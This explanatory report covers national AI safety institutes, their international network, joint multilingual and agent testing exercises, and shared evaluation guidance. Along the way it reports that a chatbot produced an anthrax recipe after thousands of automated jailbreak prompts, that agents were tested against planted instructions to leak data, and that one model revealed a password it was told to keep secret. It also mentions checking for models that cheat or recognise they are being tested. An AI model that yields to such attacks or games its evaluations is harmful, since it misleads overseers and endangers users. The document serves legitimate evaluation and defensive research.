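# Do national AI safety institutes need common evaluation practice, and what happens when a major AI power stays out?

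## What do national AI safety institutes do, and what network links them?

A national AI safety institute is a technical body within or close to a government. It tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and tells officials what it finds. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Other governments later set up similar bodies under various names. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have worked together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which China has never joined.

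Each member tests models with its own staff and tools, so two members can test the same model and get different results. How much this matters depends on what the tests involve.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. DualChem, a chemistry test that the US company Scale AI developed with the US government's institute and published in October 2026, shows most of the steps in an evaluation.

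Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The worry was "dual use", meaning that the process that makes a useful substance may also make a harmful one, so a question about synthesis can be innocent or not. The testers wanted to know how much a model adds to what a novice already knows, known as "uplift", and where current safeguards fall short.

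Experts then put together 600 questions on matters such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and a model trained on the test questions may score well by recalling the answers. Such questions measure uplift only indirectly, because they show what the model knows but not what a novice could do with its answers.

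Testers also need access to the model itself. That is easy when the model is on sale or open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Scale, for example, tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. To test an unreleased model, testers need the developer's permission, known as pre-deployment access, and being a government body helps a great deal in getting it.

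Once testers have access to a model, they have to draw out what it can do. This is called elicitation, and it covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget they use. A New York Times reporter watched four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The chatbot declined. The team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A tester who had stopped at the first refusal would have recorded the model as safe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Because testers can always try more, a failure to extract something shows only that a particular team did not manage it with the time and money it had.

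Scoring requires judgement. On DualChem, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Scale also found large differences between the models' and the experts' assessments of how dangerous the questions were. The models answered most of the questions they flagged as dual-use, and their refusals did not track the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected. Somebody still has to decide whether 67 percent is alarming, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that this judgement belongs to the government.

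Finally, the tester reports its findings and chooses who receives them. UK AISI publishes research and tells developers about flaws, which they try to fix before reporting back. It also shares a good deal of its work only with certain government agencies and companies.

Two institutes could agree on the risk and still differ at every later step. One could write harder questions than the other, get a later version of the model, or test it for sixty hours instead of six. They could also grade the same answer differently.

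### Powers and their limits

An institute that finds a serious flaw can tell the developer, a minister or the public, but in most countries it cannot order anyone to do anything. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were governmental, technical bodies concerned with the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers. The exception among the Network's members is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the Union's AI law across its whole market and also runs evaluations like the institutes.

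Institutes' access to models depends mostly on developers' consent. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses it. Developers have reasons to agree, since expert attackers find security flaws for them before criminals do, and a government test may reassure customers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to the US road-safety agency's star ratings for crash safety, which most carmakers willingly sign up for because a reputation for safety helps them sell cars.

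But a developer can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, and a government can pressure it to do so. In 2026 the US government asked American companies to withhold unreleased models from the British institute, and Anthropic stopped UK officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

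The depth of this access is also in some doubt. UK AISI says on its *About* page that it works with the companies and has "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both may be true, of different companies or kinds of information, but an outsider cannot tell. This dependence on companies for access is one reason some analysts, according to Araujo and colleagues, have asked whether closeness to industry might impair the institutes' impartiality.

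### The Network and its members

The first links between institutes were bilateral. The American and British institutes, for instance, signed a memorandum in April 2024. Wider cooperation began on 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at a summit in South Korea. They agreed to promote "complementarity and interoperability in our technical methodologies and overall approaches", but did not define either term. They also listed possible steps, including sharing or jointly creating evaluations and promoting international standards.

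Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at that summit, and its members first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya became a member without having signed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The plans for testing include common best practices and joint exercises in which several members test the same models and compare results. Each of the four paragraphs contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the statement does not oblige members to test alike or to accept one another's findings.

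In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents this reform as "pro-innovation". CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025, where the network dropped "safety institutes" for its present name and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to priorities that had evolved along with the technology. The AI Security Institute later described the change as a refocusing on the science of evaluation.

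Improving measurement is a narrower job than the one the network's founders gave themselves in San Francisco, and it makes it harder to avoid discussing how similar the members' tests are. Members can discuss safety while using ten different methods, but to improve measurement they have to ask whether their measurements agree.

The members had just completed their first guidance document on good practice when they met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists comparability between evaluations as one of its aims.

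The American body has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which he announced through the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of its published work still carries the older name. Its mandate gives it an open stake in what a common evaluation practice would look like. According to NIST, besides testing models, it is to represent US interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and help secure American dominance of international standards. In a February 2026 statement about the Network, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, alongside high-quality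 measurement.

Three of the ten members are European (the United Kingdom, France and the European Union), two are North American (the United States and Canada), four are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), and one is African (Kenya). Their resources differ widely. The British institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, according to the AI Security Institute's profile. Its US counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. At the exchange rate in that article, the British budget is nearly nine times as large, although the companies that build most of the leading models are American.

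The figures for the other institutes are older and measure slightly different things. Araujo and colleagues listed €46.5 million in set-up money for the EU's AI Office, C$50 million for Canada, and $37 million that Singapore provided in 2022 for the centre that later became its institute. They marked the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as unclear. Australia opened its centre only in 2026.

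Access to models is even more uneven. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The other eight members had to rely on what the British, the Americans or Anthropic chose to tell them.

China did not sign in Seoul and has not joined the Network since. The New York Times counts both China and India among the countries that have formed institutes similar to Britain's, but neither belongs to the Network, so the lack of an institute does not by itself explain China's absence.

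### Five levels of interoperability

People who call for the institutes to be "interoperable" can mean very different things. CSIS defined regulatory interoperability as the degree to which countries' regulatory systems "can smoothly interface and interact", which is about rules. For tests, interoperability is the degree to which one institute can understand, compare and use another's evaluations. It can be divided into five levels, from least to most demanding: shared vocabulary, shared methods, comparable results, mutual recognition and a single standard. No government or institute has officially adopted this list.

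Shared vocabulary means that institutes use the same words for the same things. For example, Singapore's institute has published advice on the difference between a model and a system. A commercial chatbot is a system made up of a model plus filters, instructions and tools. Suppose one institute tests the whole system and finds that it refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, while another tests the bare model and finds that it refuses 60 percent. Both results can be correct, but if both institutes write "the model" in their reports, readers will think they disagree. Institutes need at least a shared vocabulary to understand each other's work, and they didn't have one at the start. In 2024 CSIS found no consensus even on what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system.

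With shared methods, institutes also follow the same procedures or use the same software, but each picks its own risks and writes its own tasks. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, so an office in Nairobi can use it to build a test in Swahili and a researcher in London can follow how the test ran. The need for shared methods is mainly economic, because an institute with a small staff cannot build everything itself.

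Results are comparable when a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models, not a difference in how the institutes tested them. This requires much more than shared vocabulary and software. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in 30 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30 percent. An institute that allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Even if the institutes use identical vocabulary and software, these scores will mislead anyone who compares them. Institutes need comparable results to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, or whether a second institute has confirmed the first one's finding.

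Mutual recognition is an agreement by which countries accept each other's test results without repeating the tests. If Japan agreed to treat a British evaluation of Mythos as its own, that would be recognition. In April 2026 security experts widely cited the British findings, but citing a result does not commit anyone to accept it in place of their own test. Recognition would help developers, who would rather submit a model once than ten times, and institutes that have no access to the models themselves. It is most useful where the law requires a test, because a foreign result can then satisfy the requirement. Most institutes have no such requirement, so among the network's members the question matters most in practice to the EU's AI Office.

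A single standard would prescribe the same tests, procedures and thresholds for every institute. For instance, all ten members would run the same 600 chemistry questions, with the same number of attempts and the same marking, and would raise the alarm at the same score. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for something similar at the United Nations in September 2026, when LBC reported that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, though he was talking about how companies develop the technology, not about test procedures. The claim that institutes need a single standard assumes that differences between them do harm even when everyone understands them, perhaps because developers could seek out the most lenient tester.

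CSIS recommended a less demanding "common measuring stick." Governments would share a scale so that their results are comparable, but each would set its own threshold according to how much risk it will accept, as they do with cars and aircraft.

Institutes also do not have to reach the levels in order. A government short of staff may accept an ally's results without proof that its own tests would have given comparable ones. Two rivals may run an identical test and still each insist on repeating the other's work. The lower levels do not require membership. Inspect is free for anyone to use, so a Chinese laboratory can adopt the British institute's methods without any agreement between the two governments. Mutual recognition, however, requires both governments' consent.

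## How much do results differ when several institutes test the same model?

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, to find out how closely their evaluations agree. In the simplest case, three institutes gave the same model the same reading test and got scores up to nine points apart. The later exercises added translation, human graders and models that use tools, which created new sources of disagreement even among careful testers.

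All the models tested are now old, and in two of the exercises the members hid which model had earned which score. The results are evidence about testing methods, not about what AI can do today.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in a pilot described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a model loses marks if it makes up an answer. Members acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably too easy by then to separate good models, but they wanted to try out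 testing together.

On GSM8K, the three teams used nearly the same method. Each showed the model eight worked examples before every question and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But the American score was 96.4 percent and Singapore's was 89.9. The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the program cut it off. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

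Singapore had recorded an error rate of 10.1 percent, about six points above the corrected figure of 3.8 percent. If the test had measured how often a safeguard failed, the same fault would have made failures look more than two and a half times as common as they were.

On SQuAD 2.0, the teams wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the results. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model's answer includes).

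| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The Americans got more out of the model because they had spent extra time improving their prompts, not because anyone had made a mistake. Which score is better depends on its use. The British score may be closer to what an ordinary user will get, while someone worried about a determined attacker needs the American score or a higher one. The figures also don't show which change had the most effect, because the Americans altered the reasoning and the instructions together. Members found that they understood the model better when they reported a range of scores from several prompting strategies. They also discussed writing down the method before a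 test begins, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the result.

Only the American institute ran another benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Translation and grading

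Singapore and Japan led the work on languages in the February 2025 exercise, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues later published the full language results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with about 700 prompts in English. They also tested the models with as many of these prompts as they could translate into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts concerned crime, privacy and intellectual property, and some were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

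Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each institute then graded responses in languages its people could read. Canada graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, for example, and Kenya graded Kiswahili. Australia graded Mandarin with researchers from the national science agency, a university and several smaller groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third model marked each response acceptable or unacceptable. Human graders then marked the same responses, and their marks counted where the two disagreed. On average, 85.1 percent of one tested model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Most languages scored below English, but within about 10 to 15 percent of it.

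Some of the gap between languages came from the translations. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version asked it to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. The Telugu team worked from an English translation of prompts first written in Japanese, so any error in the English carried over. One model also answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, which makes it doubtful that the test measured safety in Telugu at all.

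Laws also differ between countries. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so supplying the poem there would have been legal.

The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses, 15 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. In four of the ten languages the figure was 5 percent or less. Even a modest rate of disagreement can hide a large error. The Japanese team's human graders found 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable. The judge rejected 41 of these and none that people had accepted. Given the same transcripts, an institute that relied on the judge would have reported that about 10 percent of responses were unacceptable, while one that used human graders would have reported 20 percent.

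The judge erred most often when a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge marked the secret as safe. The Canadian team found that the judge gave the same gunslinger story different verdicts depending on whether the hero had a Western or an Afghan name.

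Human graders are also inconsistent. South Korea's institute had four reviewers who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. A French and an English grader read two similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so the graders may account for up to a fifth. The graders could also see which model they were marking and what the judge had decided. This may have pulled their marks towards the judge's, in which case the true disagreement was larger.

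Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment. This was the closest the exercise came to a second laboratory repeating the first one's work, but Vij and colleagues list no finding from it in their summary.

In the hacking tests, the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. It ran everything ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that the review went faster than in the pilot because the members had agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the British program Inspect throughout. Having a single institute run all the tests probably helped too, since there were no differing scores to reconcile.

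### Agents that use tools

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that plan, use tools and act in several steps. Nine members took part, all except the United States, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the detailed report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send away money or private data, which the agent had to ignore. In the rest, the request was harmless but vague, or carried a risk the user had not noticed, and the agent had to complete it safely or ask for clarification. The French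 team warned that an overall pass rate is extremely hard to interpret because an agent can fail by helping too much or too little.

Human graders passed one agent, a large model with unpublished parameters, on between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language. They passed the other, a smaller open-weight model, on between 14 and 35 percent. The two automated judges disagreed with the human grades in about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average.

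The judges were sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, which makes their errors harder to correct than a constant bias would be. In the English tasks with planted instructions to leak information, Japanese graders passed one agent 84 percent of the time, while one judge passed it 28 percent of the time. In the harmless tasks without a planted instruction, the graders passed the other agent 28 percent of the time, while the same judge passed it 72 percent of the time.

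The human figures also differ somewhat from each other. Singapore ran the English tasks once, so every team should have used the same transcripts. Yet for the harmless tasks without a planted instruction, the Australian team reports a 12 percent pass rate in English for the smaller agent, while the Japanese team reports 28 percent for what appears to be the same agent. There were only 25 such tasks, so the gap is four tasks. Seah and colleagues do not explain it. The teams may have treated technical breakdowns differently, since the Australians attribute most of this agent's failures to tools that did not run properly.

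Translation became harder too, because the institutes now had to translate parts of the tools as well as the prompts. In some Telugu tasks, the agent turned a person's name back into English letters, and the tool, which expected Telugu script, found no match. The Canadian team found that one agent resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspected this was because it was less able to follow instructions in Farsi. If so, its safety score would get worse as its Farsi improved.

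The hacking tests came closest to a controlled experiment, because the institutes started from a common baseline and changed one setting at a time. The British, Australian and EU bodies ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. In both, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into something or decoding it. The baseline was ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), two tools for running commands and programs, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

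| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39 percent; Model F changed little |
| Token budget doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt with extra reasoning instructions or a worked example | No significant effect overall; Model E fell from 67.5 percent to about 62 or 63 on Intercode |
| One of the two main tools removed | No significant effect overall; agents found workarounds but used far more tokens |
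| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most of these changes mattered so little. They caution that the exercise covered only two models and a few variations, and that the margins of error remained wide, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not rule one out. The token budget can still matter. On Cybench, both models had solved only about 5 percent of tasks after 150,000 tokens and kept improving for some time, so an institute with a small computing budget could easily have stopped too early.

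Temperature shows how two set-ups can look alike on paper and still differ. Model F also had limits on how unlikely a word it could choose, which Model E lacked, and Seah and colleagues think this may have protected it. Two institutes could both report a temperature of 1.0 and be running different tests. (The report's closing recommendations, and the summary from UK AISI, name Model F as the one that suffered at high temperatures. The report's own statistical analysis points to Model E.)

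Scores on about half of the Intercode tasks would have depended on whether testers averaged over attempts or counted a single success as enough. Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model F had mixed results on 45.

Some failures had little to do with the models' abilities. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The institutes searched for error messages and found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. A more capable model would probably have worked around many of these faults, but they may have lowered both models' scores.

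### Telling a real difference from chance

Specialists in measurement distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories carry out the test. Statisticians measure the spread in each case as a variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and the two are related:

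reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

Nearly all of the variation in the pilot's SQuAD scores lay between the institutes. Their three scores (73.3, 77.5 and 82.7) have a variance of about 22. If the British and American margins of ±0.4 and ±0.3 reflect chance within each institute's test, they correspond to variances of about 0.16 and 0.09. Three institutes are too few for a firm estimate, and these three deliberately used different prompts. Repeating the British test ten times would have made the British score more precise, but it would not have narrowed the gap with the American score.

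No exercise has yet properly measured how much of the variation in results comes from which institute runs the test. That would require several institutes to each run the same test several times from the same instructions. In July 2025, the institutes instead divided the test variations among themselves. Seah and colleagues' preferred statistical model has terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test.

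Chance also enters through the choice of tasks. Suppose two institutes each draw 100 tasks independently from the same large pool, and the same model solves 42 percent of one institute's tasks and 55 percent of the other's. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. The actual gap of 13 points is less than twice that. Even if the institutes tested in exactly the same way, luck would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one comparison out of fifteen, so chance could explain it. With 400 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The same 13 points are then nearly four standard errors, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The institutes would have good reason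 to compare their code and prompts, as the three teams did in the pilot.

This formula assumes that each institute drew its own tasks. If both use the same ones, they need a paired analysis, which compares the results task by task. For the July 2025 exercise, South Korea's institute published the counts needed to compare the English and Korean versions of the same tasks this way. Of 239 pairs, 62 passed in both languages, 118 failed in both, 50 passed only in English and 9 passed only in Korean. The pass rate was 47 percent in English and 30 percent in Korean. If these were independent samples, the 17-point gap would have a standard error of 4.4 points. Pairing reduces it to 3.0 points, because task difficulty affects both versions equally and largely cancels out.

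Two institutes could compare their results in the same way, but only if they shared them task by task. After the pilot's debugging, the American and British scores on GSM8K still differed by 1.6 points. Without the results for each question, an outsider can't say with confidence whether the difference was due to chance.

### What a shared protocol would change

A shared protocol, a set of written instructions that every institute follows, could fix the prompts, the worked examples, the temperature and related settings, the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. It could also specify how the program picks out the model's answer, which would have prevented Singapore's low first score. These differences come from the institutes' choices, so they disappear when every institute makes the same ones.

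The shared choice may still be a bad one. If all three institutes had used the British prompt for SQuAD, they would have agreed on a score of about 73 and missed the better performance the American institute got from the model. The wrong file name in the Intercode task would have misled every institute that used it, and their matching results would have looked like confirmation. Identical settings can also suit one model better than another. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend trying out settings on a few tasks for each model before the full test. A good protocol might prescribe how to choose the temperature rather than fix its value.

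A protocol would reduce differences in translation and grading but not remove them. It can name the judge model, define a refusal and require a second translator to check the first. It can also hide the judge's verdicts from the graders, as the July 2025 exercise did by moving them to a separate sheet after feedback on the previous round. But the graders in February 2025 already had detailed guides and still disagreed. South Korea's institute suggested using a scale of several grades instead of just acceptable or unacceptable, which would at least show which cases are borderline.

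Results would still vary by chance under any protocol, though more tasks and more runs reduce this variation. Local laws and dangers would also still differ. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the same output may carry little risk in one place and be dangerous in another, because infrastructure, institutions and the behaviour of hostile groups vary. Two institutes could therefore follow the same instructions, record the same answers and reasonably reach different verdicts on the model.

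## What have the institutes agreed to do alike, and what is still open?

The Network's members have published two documents on good practice: a short list of principles in February 2026 and a 20-page guide to automated tests in July 2026. Evaluators who follow both will choose their settings carefully and record them, but they may still choose different ones because the members have not written a shared protocol with fixed settings.

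### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

The principles came out of the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus. These cover most of an evaluation, but not the choice of test.

Before they start, evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for. They should decide whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust prompts and settings to match. Even when resources are limited, they should include quality checks, such as reading transcripts. To make results valid, they should estimate uncertainty and use realistic scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. They should also consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures. Their reports should explain the methods well enough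 for others to replicate the results, describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's performance, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

Few careful testers would object to the February principles, which limits how much the principles can change. The British and American reading tests in the pilot used different prompts and produced different scores, but both would satisfy the principles if each institute explained what it was trying to measure. A reader with both reports could then see why the scores differ.

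The principles are not binding, and the two leading members present them differently. The American version, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), calls the consensus "preliminary", describes it as one on automated evaluations, and notes that it reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. It also gives political reasons for CAISI's participation, including to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British version contains no such language.

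Members left five questions open, and by July individual institutes had published papers on three of them, according to the AI Security Institute.

When money, time and access are short, the French institute recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step, then starting with light tests to see whether there is anything to pursue. Members agree that they should test whole systems but don't yet know how to do it well. For this, Singapore's institute wants realistic test environments and a mixture of marking by fixed rules, language models and people.

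Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as chemical or hacking datasets and ways around safeguards. This is sensible, but it makes the tests that matter most for security the hardest for outsiders to replicate. Institutes could exchange the withheld material in confidence, but neither of the Network's documents sets up a way to do so.

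Members also could not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be, or on whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Disagreement over risk models makes it hard to set common thresholds, because no one can tell whether a score of 67 percent on a chemistry test is alarming without working out what an attacker could do with that much knowledge.

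### The July guidance, stage by stage

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its first guidance, *Best Practice*, for the outside testers that governments and businesses will need to help them decide how to adopt AI. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, marks the answers. It deals mostly with capabilities and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests instead of writing new ones. It does not commit the Network's ten members to test this way themselves.

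An evaluator first decides why it is running the test and defines exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. This definition limits what the evaluator can claim from the results. For example, a high score on science questions does not establish that a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

The evaluator chooses a test by surveying public benchmarks and recording what each one is meant to measure and how well it does so. The evaluator should read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether they may have been in the models' training data.

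Members say evaluators should always mark answers with the same criteria and graders, but may vary the prompts and settings used to generate those answers to suit each model. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

Members are much more specific about how to improve a prompt without inflating the score. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, some of that result is luck. The members recommend splitting the questions into three groups. The evaluator explores by hand on a few (two to five, say), tunes its prompts and settings on 70 to 80 percent, and reports the score on the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which it has not looked at before. They call these shares a rule of thumb, since a very large test doesn't need so many questions for tuning.

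This costs precision. On a test with 600 questions, reserving 25 percent leaves 150 for the final score. For a model that answers about half of them correctly, the standard error rises from

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.02, or 2 points,

to

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.04, or 4 points.

Where a benchmark has no ready-made split, each evaluator makes its own, so two institutes could both follow the advice and still report scores on mostly different questions. That would make a question-by-question comparison nearly impossible. An agreed split for each public benchmark would solve this, but the guidance doesn't include any.

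Evaluators should also record the temperature, the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning they allowed and whether safeguards were on. They should name the company that hosted the model, because hosts may serve the same model in versions that perform differently. If a language model marks the answers, people should mark a representative sample as a check. The Network advises starting with small runs, keeping complete logs and reading transcripts, especially of failures. Evaluators should look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested.

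An evaluator whose score is far from the developer's published score should investigate why. Doing so could have caught the fault behind Singapore's low first score in the pilot. It could also bias the results, because an evaluator that looks for faults only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

Members did not give analysis and reporting a separate stage. They ask for margins of error and for statistics that fit the purpose, such as worst cases in a risk assessment. They expressly leave out how to interpret results, so they set no score at which an evaluator should raise the alarm. Members call preregistration (writing down and approving the method before the test begins) best practice, but they mention it only in the glossary.

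### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance also excludes tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and skills that only an expert can judge. Most of what the members tested together in 2025 falls under these exclusions. The guidance also gives no advice on translation, although attention to languages is one of the eight areas of consensus.

Members say that many of their recommendations also apply to agents, and they refer readers elsewhere for the rest. The AI Security Institute says members will give agents particular attention in further guidance. The common written practice is currently best developed for question-and-answer tests. In the joint exercises, disagreements about safeguards and agents were the hardest to resolve.

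Human uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only other tools, such as internet search, are also out of scope. The Network instead refers evaluators to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which draws on established practice in fields such as psychology, economics and biology. Institutes can follow RAND's suggestions, but the Network's members have not adopted them.

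### CAISI's draft practices

Much of the Network's guidance follows a draft that CAISI published on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the consensus appeared. The draft is voluntary and covers both language models and AI agents, and CAISI took comments on it until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is for developers, companies that use AI, and outside testers.

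CAISI's draft and the Network's version match closely on how to design and run a test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through CAISI's draft practice by practice. In both the draft and the Network's version, evaluators define an objective, choose a benchmark, design a protocol, run it and debug it. They design the protocol for comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and cost control.

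CAISI and the Network differ on publishing detailed results. CAISI's draft has a third section, on analysis and reporting. According to the Princeton researchers, it recommends that evaluators consider publishing results item by item, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Network asks evaluators to keep such records but not to publish them. Without item-level results, a second institute cannot make the kind of paired comparison that South Korea's counts allowed.

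The Princeton researchers also have a criticism that applies to both documents. They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 500 times and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Suppose two agents each succeed 70 percent of the time. One always fails on the same tasks, so users can learn to avoid them, while the other fails on different tasks every time. A user can't tell them apart from a single run. The researchers therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas CAISI and the Network treat the number of runs as a trade-off between precision and cost. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

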